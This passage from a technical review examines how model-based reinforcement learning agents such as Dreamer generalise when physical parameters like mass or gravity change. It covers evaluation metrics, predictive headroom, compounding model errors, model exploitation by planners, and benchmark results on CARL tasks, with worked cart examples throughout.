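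Distances on such a map can be misleading. Suppose the agent trains on cart masses between 1 and 2 kg. Test masses of 0.5 and 2.5 kg are equally far outside that range, but a push changes the cart's speed in proportion to 1/m. If the effect of a push is 1 at 1 kg, it is 0.5 at 2 kg, 0.4 at 2.5 kg and 2 at 0.5 kg. The 2.5 kg cart therefore responds only slightly less than the heaviest training cart, while the 0.5 kg cart responds twice as strongly as the lightest.

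Interpolation isn't always easy, or even possible. In one of Yan and colleagues' tasks, the agent steers a point mass with a motor whose strength is −3, −2, 2 or 3 in training, where a negative value reverses the force. They tested extrapolation at −4 and 4. A strength of 0 would count as interpolation, but the motor would produce no force, so no agent could succeed.

### The generalisation gap

The most direct measure of what an agent loses is the generalisation gap, which subtracts a policy's average return in the test contexts from its average return in the training contexts:

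gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

The size of the gap alone can be a misleading measure of how good an agent is or how well it generalises. A random policy has a gap close to zero because it is about equally bad everywhere. A large gap may simply mean that the test contexts are harder. For example, a motor of limited strength takes longer to bring a heavy cart up to speed, so even a perfect controller gets less reward with it.

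The gap and the test score can also rank agents differently. Consider two agents whose scores run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

B has the smaller gap, but A does better in the test contexts, so A is the better choice if those contexts are typical of deployment. If they are not, Kirk and colleagues see some reason to prefer B, because its performance is less likely to differ greatly from what its developers saw in training. For example, if deployment were twice as far from training as the test was, and each agent lost as much again, A would score 0.25 and B 0.40. Real losses may not grow this steadily, though, and testing at one distance cannot show how they grow. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for example to break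 ties.

### Normalised scores

Researchers can allow for harder contexts by measuring each return against two references from the same context:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

The normalised score in each context is 0 for a random policy and 1 for an expert, meaning an agent trained in that context. Suppose the random policy earns nothing with either cart, the expert for the 1 kg cart earns 100, the expert for the 2 kg cart earns 80, and the agent under test earns 95 and 76. The raw gap is 19 points, but the normalised gap is zero because the agent scores 0.95 in both contexts.

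The result depends on how good the expert is. Prasanna and colleagues trained experts for only some contexts and used the nearest expert for the rest. Each expert's score is the best of five training runs, so an average run trained directly in the test context would usually score somewhat below 1. A small shortfall is therefore weak evidence of poor generalisation. Some contexts are also hard for the expert to learn in. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an agent that slightly outperformed the reference policy, called an oracle, when mass and damping were doubled. The paper suggests this happened because the data recorded from the heavier bodies covered fewer situations, as the policy that collected it had struggled to move around.

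Normalisation does not always correct for the difficulty of individual contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) rescales returns with one lower and one upper bound for each environment. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but a heavy walker is still scored against the same bounds as a light one.

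### Averages that leave out the worst cases

After normalising scores, researchers have to combine them across many contexts and training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median can stay the same even if nearly half the scores fall to zero. The interquartile mean also needs fewer training runs than the median to detect a real difference.

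That matters because most studies have few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that studies typically used 3 to 10, whereas a reliable median on one set of Atari games needed closer to 50 to 100. They also reanalysed results on the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of many of the walkers and other simulated bodies in this field, and found that most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. Agarwal and colleagues advise publishing confidence intervals, which they compute by repeatedly resampling the runs.

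For changed physics, though, the interquartile mean has a serious drawback, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which may include the contexts in which the robot falls over. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 in all eight test contexts, while another scores 0.9 in six and 0 in two. Both have an interquartile mean of 0.9, but their ordinary means are 0.9 and 0.675.

Agarwal and colleagues offer two further measures that would show the difference. A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each score. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. It would be 0.1 for the steady agent and 0.325 for the other. Prasanna and colleagues summarise their results as interquartile means over contexts, so these are best read alongside the scores for individual contexts.

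### Prediction error and return

Measuring a world model's prediction error in the new context is useful, but it can't replace measuring return, as a worked example with the cart shows.

Suppose the planner chooses the push that, according to its model, will bring the cart exactly to the target speed in one step, and let e be the current difference from that speed. If the model has learned a mass of 1 kg and the cart weighs 2 kg, each push achieves half of what the planner intended. The difference shrinks to e/2, then e/4, and after five pushes about 3% of it remains. If the model has learned 2 kg and the cart weighs 1 kg, each push has twice the intended effect, so the difference alternates between e and −e and the cart never reaches the target speed. Both models are wrong by a factor of two, but the first agent loses a little reward at the start while the second keeps losing it for the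 whole episode.

The two measures are also loosely connected in larger experiments. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared 1,000 models of a cart and pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. When the evaluation data covered the full range of states, there was no clear trend between a model's accuracy and the reward an agent earned with it. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to training the model to predict accurately when the agent needs predictions that lead to good actions. A model can be accurate in most situations but wrong in the few that determine the outcome, as with the row gate.

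Good predictions can also accompany poor control. In one of MechanismGrid's unseen settings, each move was two steps long. With 256 records, Yan and colleagues' models predicted 88% of moves correctly, but the agents reached the goal in only 9% of tasks. When the researchers gave the planner an exact way to decode the predicted states and measure their distance from the goal, success rose to 41%, so a large part of the failure came from how the planner evaluated the predictions.

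Conversely, return is a limited test of a world model. A player in an unfamiliar game must explore and work out the goal as well as learn the rules, so *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* argues that task performance alone cannot isolate the model's quality. Prediction error is the better measure of what a model has learned, while return is more useful for judging whether the agent can do its task.

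### Does randomised physics test context inference?

Many studies vary gravity or mass between episodes and compare an agent that infers the context with one that does not. If the two do equally well, the reason may be that the current state and action already contain nearly everything needed to predict the next state. Equal performance therefore does not establish that inferring the context is useless, or that the simpler agent does it implicitly.

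Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure this possibility with a quantity they call predictive headroom. It compares two ideal predictors of the next state. One knows the state, the action and the context, and the other knows only the state and the action. Headroom is the average amount by which the context lowers the prediction penalty, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. In symbols,

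headroom = I(c; s' | s, a) = E[ KL( T(s' | s, a, c) ‖ T̄(s' | s, a) ) ]

I is the mutual information between the context and the next state, given the current state and action, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. T̄ is the best prediction without the context. It averages the possible dynamics, weighting each context by how likely it is given the current state and action:

T̄(s' | s, a) = Σ_c d(c | s, a) T(s' | s, a, c)

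Suppose the cart's mass is 1 kg or 2 kg with equal probability. If the current speed gives no information about the mass, a push can lead to two equally likely new speeds. The uninformed predictor gives each a probability of ½, so the headroom is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the motor is off, a cart of either mass coasts at the same speed and the headroom is zero. Headroom can also be low when the motor is on. After some random pushing, light carts tend to be moving faster, so even a model without memory can use the current speed as partial evidence of the mass. At a speed where nine carts in ten are light, the predictor can give the light cart's response a probability of 0.9, and the headroom falls to about 0.33 nats.

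Smirnov and colleagues separate the effects of uninformative situations and revealing states by calculating the quantity in three ways. The fixed version compares the dynamics over a standard set of states and actions, with every context weighted by its original probability. The matched version keeps those weights but uses the states and actions that the agent visits. The visited version, which is the headroom, also updates the weights to reflect which contexts tend to lead to each state.

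They applied this to three simulated environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. In Wind, a hidden wind may push an agent across a small grid after each move, unless a wall stops it. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point whose position and velocity are visible.

| Environment | Fixed | Matched | Visited (headroom) |
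|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. In Resistance it was low from the start, because an action either works or fails whatever the hidden probability, so knowing that probability improves a single prediction only slightly. In Wind, knowing the context would help a lot in a typical state. Using the visited states removes 29% of the fixed value, partly because an agent pressed against a wall doesn't drift. Updating the weights then removes 88% of what remains, because the wind has usually carried the agent to a position that reveals the wind's direction.

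Attractor's fixed and matched values are equal because, away from the boundaries, the choice of corner shifts the next state by the same amount wherever the point is. With four equally likely corners, complete knowledge of the context amounts to ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A single step could supply nearly three quarters of this to a predictor that started with no information about the context. In practice, the position and velocity have already supplied most of that information, and only 0.109 nats remain.

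If the state accumulates evidence about the context, erasing it should raise the headroom. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by moving the agent to a random position and direction during the episode without changing the wind. Headroom in Wind rose from 0.078 to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and to 0.723 with one every two. In Attractor, randomising the position and stopping the point every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but randomising the position alone raised it only to 0.143. Much of the evidence therefore seems to lie in the velocity.

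The resets also change which states the agent visits, so they don't isolate the effect of lost evidence. In Wind, the final value with resets (0.723) is higher than the matched value without them (0.620), which could not happen if the resets had only erased evidence.

These results make a lack of improvement from a context encoder weaker evidence that the encoder has failed, because when headroom is low it may be working perfectly well and have nothing to add. Smirnov and colleagues point out that the encoder could still make learning easier in that case, because a real model falls short of the ideal predictor. They recommend publishing the headroom along with the list of randomised quantities, and warn that widening the range of those quantities does not reliably increase the headroom.

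Smirnov and colleagues do not show how much headroom the established benchmarks have. They mention CARL, the suite that Prasanna and colleagues and Röder and colleagues used, but measure headroom only in their own three environments, whose exact dynamics are known. All the actions were random, and a trained policy would visit other states. The measure also covers only a single step, while small differences in prediction may add up over a long plan. The study did not train policies or measure returns, so the link between headroom and performance remains untested.

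Even with high headroom, an agent may not need to know the context to act well. The mass of a cart strongly affects its next speed, but pushing towards the target speed is a sensible rule for any mass. Benad and colleagues therefore classify contexts by the actions they require. Contexts overlap if one policy that ignores them can do well in all of them, as is often true of mass or gravity. Contexts such as the swapped motor wires do not overlap, because every policy that ignores the context and has no memory does badly in at least one of them.

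Benad and colleagues tested model-free agents and pooled scores from training and test contexts. With overlapping contexts, domain randomisation scored 0.71, the same as an agent that received the context as an extra input. With non-overlapping contexts, domain randomisation scored 0.41 and the agent with the extra input scored 0.74. A recurrent agent that did not receive the context scored 0.73 in both cases, although its network was also larger. One of the overlapping tasks was a walker with varying gravity and actuator strength, the same pair of quantities that Prasanna and colleagues and Röder and colleagues varied. Simple domain randomisation was enough on this task. If the same is true of model-based agents, the task can test whether an agent copes with changed physics, but it is a weak test of whether the agent has worked out what changed.

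## Why a small change in dynamics can defeat a learned model

Domain randomisation can help only if the training contexts vary. If every training cart weighs 1 kg, a world model can predict all of its training data perfectly without representing mass, by adding u dt to the speed at each step, where u is the applied force and dt is the length of the step. The model's weights then encode a fixed ratio between the force and the change in speed.

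A load that raises the mass to 1.2 kg makes every push 17% less effective. This hardly matters for some tasks, but an error of this size can ruin an agent's performance in several ways. The evidence for them ranges from proof to conjecture. Much of the theory concerns models that are inaccurate because they were trained on too little data. It also applies here, because a perfect model of the old cart is an inaccurate model of the loaded one. In this case, however, more data from the old cart would not reduce the error.

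### Compounding errors

Suppose the cart starts at rest and the motor pushes with a constant force of 1 newton. The distance it travels in t seconds is t²/(2m).

| Time | Predicted distance (1 kg) | Actual distance (1.2 kg) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.50 m | 0.417 m | 0.083 m |
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 1.67 m | 0.33 m |

Each push adds the same error to the model's predicted speed, so the speed error grows with every step. The position error is the accumulated speed error, so it quadruples when the time doubles.

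Other systems can be more or less forgiving. Suppose that each step multiplies any existing error by a factor L and that the model then adds a new error ε. After H steps the total can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2ε. After 50 steps it can reach 50ε if L is 1, and about 1,160ε if L is 1.1. An upright pole is like the last case, because a small tilt makes it fall faster. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured such errors on simulated and real data and found that the system's own dynamics influenced their size and shape most. Errors in the predicted return can grow even faster, because each predicted reward depends on a state that already contains the earlier errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound that grows with the square of H when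 L is 1 and there is no discounting.

The best-known theorem on the subject is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. It compares a policy's value V in the environment with its value V̂ in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states, so it runs from 0 to 2. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it is 100 when γ is 0.99. It is squared in the second term because the model can make an error at any step and each error can affect all the rewards that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this squared factor as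 the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

The squared factor also makes the bound loose. Suppose γ is 0.99, the predicted rewards are exact and the model puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at each step, so ε_T is 0.02. The lemma then allows an error of 99 when no policy can be worth more than 100. If the model misplaces 5%, the lemma allows 495, which is impossible. The usual proof counts a fresh share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much probability the model and the environment still have in common. This is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps, which leads to

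|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The two examples now give about 50 and 83. No general bound can be lower than this one, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. There, the agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. A 1% error per step can therefore make the estimate of a policy's value off by half of the true value. An agent that picks the best policy according to the model can fall short of the best achievable value by up to twice the bound, since the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the truly best one.

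Neither version helps with the cart. A deterministic model puts all its probability on one speed, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 whether the extra load weighs 200 grams or one gram. Even the tighter bound then allows an error of 99 out of 100. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that deep reinforcement learning usually trains deterministic models to predict states close to the true ones, which does not make ε_T small. Close predictions do limit the error in the return if the value function is smooth. If the model's value estimate changes by at most K per unit of change in the state, and each prediction is off by at most ε, the error in the return is at most γKε/(1 − γ). A slightly wrong speed then does little harm on an open track, but it may do a lot of harm next to a wall, where the value can drop abruptly.

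Jiang also disputes the common view that compounding is a special weakness of model-based methods. Almost all algorithms that learn from single transitions have errors that grow at least in proportion to the horizon, and for popular model-free methods the growth is often quadratic. (Jiang describes the simulation lemma as linear in the horizon where the survey calls it quadratic, because Jiang measures the error against the largest possible value, which itself grows with the horizon.)

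Compounding is therefore proved as a worst case and measured in practice, but the theorems do not predict how much a given change in physics will reduce return.

### Lost safety margins

Suppose the cart is travelling at 1 m/s towards a wall and has to get there quickly without hitting it. With a maximum braking force of 1 newton, the 1 kg cart needs 0.5 m to stop, so the fastest safe plan is to brake fully from that distance. The 1.2 kg cart needs 0.6 m. If it also starts braking 0.5 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 0.41 m/s.

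Replanning can't prevent the collision because the brake is already at its limit. The agent measures its speed and position correctly throughout, and may well detect that it is slowing down too little, but it needed to start braking 0.1 m earlier. This extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 m/s it would be 0.4 m.

A planner that optimises better leaves less margin for error. A clumsy planner that always braked too soon would have stopped the heavy cart in time. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes a planner that enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment, for settings where a single violation ends the episode. The planner keeps a buffer around every hazard and, at each step, closes at most 5% of the remaining distance to that buffer. Younger tested it in two simulated navigation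 tasks without changing the physics, so the results do not show how large the buffer should be for a heavier robot. For the cart, a 0.1 m buffer is enough at 1 m/s but not at 2 m/s.

The collision follows from Newton's second law. It is unknown how much of the loss in experiments with learned agents comes from margins of this kind.

### Model exploitation

Picking the plan with the highest predicted return favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans would each return 10, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The estimates are right on average, but the chosen plan will almost certainly be one with an estimate of 11. Its return will be lower than predicted, but no other plan would have done better. If the model also predicts 12 for a plan that would return only 8, the agent will choose that plan and get 8 instead of 10. Training a policy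 in imagination has the same effect, because the policy shifts towards actions with high predicted returns. This is usually called model exploitation.

For the heavier cart, the model's error in the predicted change of speed is proportional to the force, so the model is most wrong about plans that rely on hard pushes or hard braking. During training, an agent such as Dreamer can correct such mistakes by trying the behaviour it overrated and learning from the result, but it cannot do this in a new context with fixed weights. Younger raises the same problem for models trained only on recorded data, where no further interaction can correct a wrong prediction.

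*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Two sets of dynamics, T and T′, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is the expected return. For example, π could be to start braking at 0.5 m and π′ to start at 0.6 m. The first is better for the 1 kg cart because it is faster, and the second is better for the 1.2 kg cart because it does not crash. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever two sets of dynamics do not rank all policies identically, as long as policies can vary continuously and neither set makes all of them equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

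The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it is less alarming than the paper's title. It does not show that a planner will find such a pair or that the reversal will be large. To limit the size, the paper derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in a step, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε in both sets of dynamics if the effective horizon is at most

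H(ε, δ) = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the model misplaces 1% of the probability and the designer will tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. For the deterministic cart, where δ is 1, the safe horizon is only 2 steps.

Some evidence suggests that exploitation can be mild in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing up, using three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. However, the comparison covered only one task, with unchanged physics. Exploitation has been proved possible, but its role in failures under changed physics remains a conjecture.

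### States that never appear in imagination

A policy trained in imagination learns only from the states that its world model generates. When the 1 kg cart starts braking 0.5 m from the wall, it is moving at 0.45 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. The heavier cart reaches the same point at 0.58 m/s. If the policy always brakes in the same way, the 1 kg cart never reaches that point at that speed, so neither the policy nor the critic was trained on that state.

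The clearest measurement comes from maze experiments in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents on a three-by-three grid with a goal in one corner. The training data contained every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from test mazes with two walls. All agents learned action values with a deep Q-network. One learned from the stored data alone, while the others learned from imagined sequences of one or ten moves, each starting from a stored state. An agent passed if, in every cell, most of its 30 training runs chose the right move.

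| Data from the two-wall mazes | Stored data only | One imagined step | Ten imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moves along the path to the goal | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Moves from the farthest cell only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Ten imagined steps were enough to find the whole route from a single cell. But the agents had no data from the new mazes, so their imagined rollouts never started in one and they could not practise there. Young and colleagues report that the models predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall mazes, so the weakness seems to lie in the values rather than the predictions. They expect planning at decision time to help, because a planner starts from the agent's current state. This requires a correct model. The rules of movement had not changed in the mazes, but if a cart became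 heavier, a planner would start from the right state and still predict the wrong motion.

Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) report in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* that existing methods, trained on recorded data from one environment, can lose up to 90% of their performance when the dynamics change. To address this, they apply simple transformations to the model's predictions, so that the policy trains under many simulated versions of the dynamics. In more than 100 changed settings, this approach significantly improved on a recent method and often succeeded where that method failed.

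All of the real data came from a single environment, so training on more varied imagined data clearly helped. But the policy also received the current transformation as an input, and at test time the agent estimated which transformation matched the new environment. The improvement could come from practice in unfamiliar states, from knowing the context, or from both. Prasanna and colleagues also warn that an agent that cannot observe its context may behave as if it were in a different one.

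### Representations tied to the training context

The four-room experiment by Mesbah and Wu shows that a model can fail in a new place even if the rules there are the same. They trained two agents, Dyna-Q and the first version of TD-MPC. Dyna-Q learns action values from both real steps and steps simulated by a one-step model. Each agent could turn left, turn right or move forward one cell if nothing was in the way. Each trained for 100,000 steps in one 13-by-13 room, with six runs for each type of observation. Mesbah and Wu then froze the weights and tested every free cell, heading and action in the other rooms.

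They measured the change in prediction error as

G = log₁₀(E_test / E_train)

where E_test is the error in a test state and E_train is the average error in the training room. A value of 0 means no change and a value of 1 means ten times the error. The ratio is necessary because Dyna-Q predicts observations while TD-MPC predicts its own latent states, so their raw errors are not comparable.

| Type of observation | What the agent receives | Prediction error in other rooms |
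|---|---|---|
| Position and direction | Global coordinates and heading | Rose, especially far outside the training range |
| Distance | Heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side | Much more stable |
| Combined | All of the above | In between |

The other rooms differed in both location and layout, so Mesbah and Wu also ran controls that separated the two. In one, they moved the training room 26 or 39 cells along one axis without rearranging its obstacles. Nothing that affects movement changed, but errors rose for agents that received global coordinates and were much more stable for agents that observed distances. The coordinates were scaled to cover 156 cells and the training room spans only 13, so the network had trained on about a twelfth of the range on each axis.

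In another control, they left the room in place but rearranged the obstacles. Errors near the changed obstacles were unavoidable with position observations because these contain no information about where the obstacles are. A final test combined the new location with the new layout.

TD-MPC's encoder did not learn to represent the same situation in the same way at every location. Mesbah and Wu tested this with linear probes, which are simple models that try to read a property from the latent state. They trained probes to recover the agent's heading and its position within the training room, then applied them unchanged elsewhere. The probes did not always transfer, and they failed most when the room moved and the agent received absolute positions. Latent states for the same heading and position within the room could also become less alike after the move.

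All of these tests kept the action rules fixed, so they measure how well a model can be reused in new places, not under new physics. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that the distance observations are an optimistic comparison, because they are designed to be insensitive to the room's location. A heavier load or stronger gravity could plausibly also take a robot to speeds and postures that its encoder represents poorly, adding to the error from the wrong dynamics.

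### Why learned models can still generalise better

The usual alternative to a world model is experience replay, in which an agent learns values by training repeatedly on stored transitions. Young and colleagues argue that a learned model can generalise better. In the maze experiment, two of the four datasets were enough for an agent with a model but not for one that used only stored data.

Their theorem gives a reason. It compares two ways of using data in deterministic environments where the reward function and the set of possible dynamics are known. The first rules out the dynamics that contradict the data, then computes the value functions for those that remain. The second keeps every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, meaning that the value of each action equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The first method never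 leaves more value functions than the second, and it sometimes leaves fewer.

Suppose the cart's mass is either 1 or 2 kg and its speed is 0.6 m/s below the target. A certain push would take the light cart to 0.2 m/s above the target and the heavy cart to 0.2 m/s below it. If the reward depends only on the size of the difference from the target speed, the two outcomes are equally good. When the light cart ends up above the target, the heavy cart's value function still satisfies the Bellman equation, so a learner that considers only values cannot rule out the heavier mass. One that considers the dynamics can tell immediately that the mass is 1 kg.

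A learned model loses its advantage over experience replay if it stores each transition separately, because it then cannot infer anything about transitions it has not observed. Young and colleagues' experiments fit this. In randomly generated mazes and a grid of buttons, where the same rules apply in many arrangements, two of their learned models outperformed replay once the tasks were complex enough and the agents had plenty of data. In an open grid where every cell had an unrelated label, the learned model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

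Errors in a model can even help. In another task, the agent earned a reward only if it activated the ends of several pipes at the same time. Some learned models outperformed an exact model because they wrongly predicted partial rewards for activating some of the ends, which guided the agent towards the real one.

Prasanna and colleagues cite this work to argue that agents with models generalise better to unseen environments. That reading is reasonable for new arrangements of familiar parts, such as new mazes, but none of the experiments changed the rules of movement between training and testing. The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics are among the possibilities the learner considers. A model with a fixed cart mass doesn't meet that assumption when the load changes.

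### When feedback is enough

In practice, planners and trained policies receive a new observation at every step, which the two-second prediction at the start of the section did not include. Suppose the planner that tries to reach the target speed in one push has a model of the 1 kg cart, but the real mass is 1.2 kg. Each push then removes five sixths of the remaining difference from the target speed, and after three pushes less than 0.5% is left. If the penalty at each step is the squared difference, the total is 2.9% higher than with a correct model. For a 1.1 kg cart it is 0.8% higher, so halving the error in the mass cuts the extra penalty by more than two thirds.

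Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study controllers that treat a slightly wrong model as correct. They prove that, for linear dynamics with quadratic penalties, such a controller's excess penalty above the optimum grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters, provided the error is small enough. A controller designed to be robust tolerates larger errors, but the bound on its excess penalty shrinks only in proportion to the error. It is therefore better to ignore the uncertainty when it is very small and to use a robust design when it is moderate.

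Feedback can also prevent errors from accumulating over a long horizon. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this for nonlinear systems under model predictive control. If the model is accurate enough, the controller pulls the system towards its target faster than the errors push it away, and a longer planning horizon does not require a more accurate model. Earlier guarantees generally weakened as the horizon grew.

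The proof requires the model's error to shrink to zero as the system approaches its target. The cart on a level track meets this condition, because a cart of any mass keeps its speed when nothing pushes it. On a slope, a heavier cart needs more force to hold it still, so the old model would be wrong even at the target. Moldenhauer and colleagues note that the guarantee then weakens and that the system may settle near the target rather than on it.

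The guarantee also requires a small error. In the worked example from Moldenhauer and colleagues, a pendulum balances upright and the only mismatch, about 1.5 millionths on their scale, comes from a numerical approximation. For the cart, with a tenth of a second between decisions, 20% more mass would cause a mismatch roughly ten thousand times larger. They say their bounds may be conservative, so larger errors may well be harmless, but the example does not establish that.

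With the one-push planner, each push multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − m_model/m_true, so the cart approaches its target as long as its real mass is more than half of what the model assumes. Swapping the motor's wires sends each correction in the wrong direction, and the difference doubles with every push.

Feedback also needs spare force and time to correct an error. The planner that holds a 1.2 kg cart at its target speed can push a little more at the next step, so the wrong mass reduces its performance by 2.9%. At the wall, the same error leads to a crash because the brake cannot supply the force needed to correct it.

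## How much performance agents lose when the physics changes

A 20% heavier load can barely affect an agent's performance or ruin it, depending on the task, so researchers have to measure the losses. Prasanna and colleagues made the first systematic measurements for Dreamer. They trained it on two simulated tasks, then tested it without further training at other values of gravity, pole length and motor strength.

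### The test environments

Both tasks come from *CARL*, a benchmark library that makes properties such as gravity adjustable in familiar reinforcement learning environments. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) built it because the field had no common set of problems for comparing methods that aim to generalise. Its environments range from classic control problems to games and the design of RNA molecules. *Contextualize Me* (2022) reports experiments on the library with model-free agents. Tasks became harder as the context, meaning the values of the adjustable properties, varied more, and agents that did not receive the context could not fully solve even simple environments.

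Prasanna and colleagues used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole, and Walker, in which a simulated two-legged body has to walk. They varied two quantities in each task, first separately and then together.

| Task | Quantity | Default | Training range | Lowest and highest test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gravity (m/s²) | 9.8 | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 and 19.6 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.1 and 1.0 |
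| Walker | Gravity (m/s²) | 9.8 | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 and 19.6 |
| Walker | Actuator strength | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 and 2.0 |

Gravity ranges from weaker than the Moon's to twice the Earth's. The listed default for actuator strength is the lowest value in its training range, so an agent trained only at the default never experiences stronger motors.

The agents observed either camera images or state features, which are numbers such as positions and speeds. They trained for 50,000 steps on CartPole and 500,000 on Walker, with ten training runs per setting. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means expert performance. The experts always worked from state features, so an image-based agent's low score may partly reflect how hard the task is to learn from images in that context.

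### Four versions of Dreamer

All four agents use DreamerV3 with the same hyperparameters. They differ in which contexts they train on and how they receive the context.

- The default agent trains in the default context only.
- The randomised agent trains across 100 sampled contexts and never receives their values.
- The appended-context agent trains on the same kind of sample and receives the context as extra numbers in each observation.
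- The fourth agent has a contextual recurrent state-space model, or cRSSM, which supplies the context c to most parts of the agent directly.

The appended-context agent's latent state must retain the context value through every imagined step, and its decoder must reconstruct that value with the rest of the observation.

cRSSM removes this burden by adding c to Dreamer's update of its running summary h, to its decoder and to its actor:

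hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)

x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c)

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c)

The critic and the predictors of reward and episode continuation also receive c directly, while the encoder and the prior receive it only through h. If c is a gravity of 12, the model uses that value at every imagined step, so the policy trains on the model's estimate of how the body moves at that gravity.

### Losses inside and outside the training range

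The table gives each agent's interpolation score, then its extrapolation score. The default agent trained in a single context, so most of the interpolation contexts were also new to it. Its two scores therefore measure its performance under moderate and large changes in physics.

| Agent | CartPole, images: pole length | Walker, features: actuator strength | Walker, features: gravity | Walker, features: both quantities |
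|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.677 / 0.059 | 0.885 / 0.479 | 0.903 / 0.561 | 0.842 / 0.520 |
| Randomised | 1.000 / 0.169 | 0.959 / 0.571 | 0.967 / 0.764 | 0.966 / 0.764 |
| Appended context | 1.000 / 0.210 | 0.926 / 0.597 | 0.966 / 0.769 | 0.972 / 0.727 |
| cRSSM | 1.000 / 0.374 | 0.998 / 0.674 | 0.985 / 0.806 | 0.982 / 0.677 |

The default walker lost fairly little performance under moderate changes, still reaching about 90% of expert level with gravity between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Larger changes cut its performance by about half. Training on varied contexts almost eliminated the loss inside the training range, but outside it even the best agent in each Walker column fell 19% to 33% short of the expert. These scores are interquartile means, so they may hide considerably worse results in individual contexts.

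On Walker, most of the improvement outside the training range came from varied training rather than from knowing the context. Averaged over the three Walker columns, extrapolation scores were 0.52 for the default agent, 0.70 for both the randomised and appended-context agents, and 0.72 for cRSSM. With camera images, the averages were 0.50 for the default agent, 0.65 for the randomised agent, 0.70 for the appended-context agent, and 0.67 for cRSSM.

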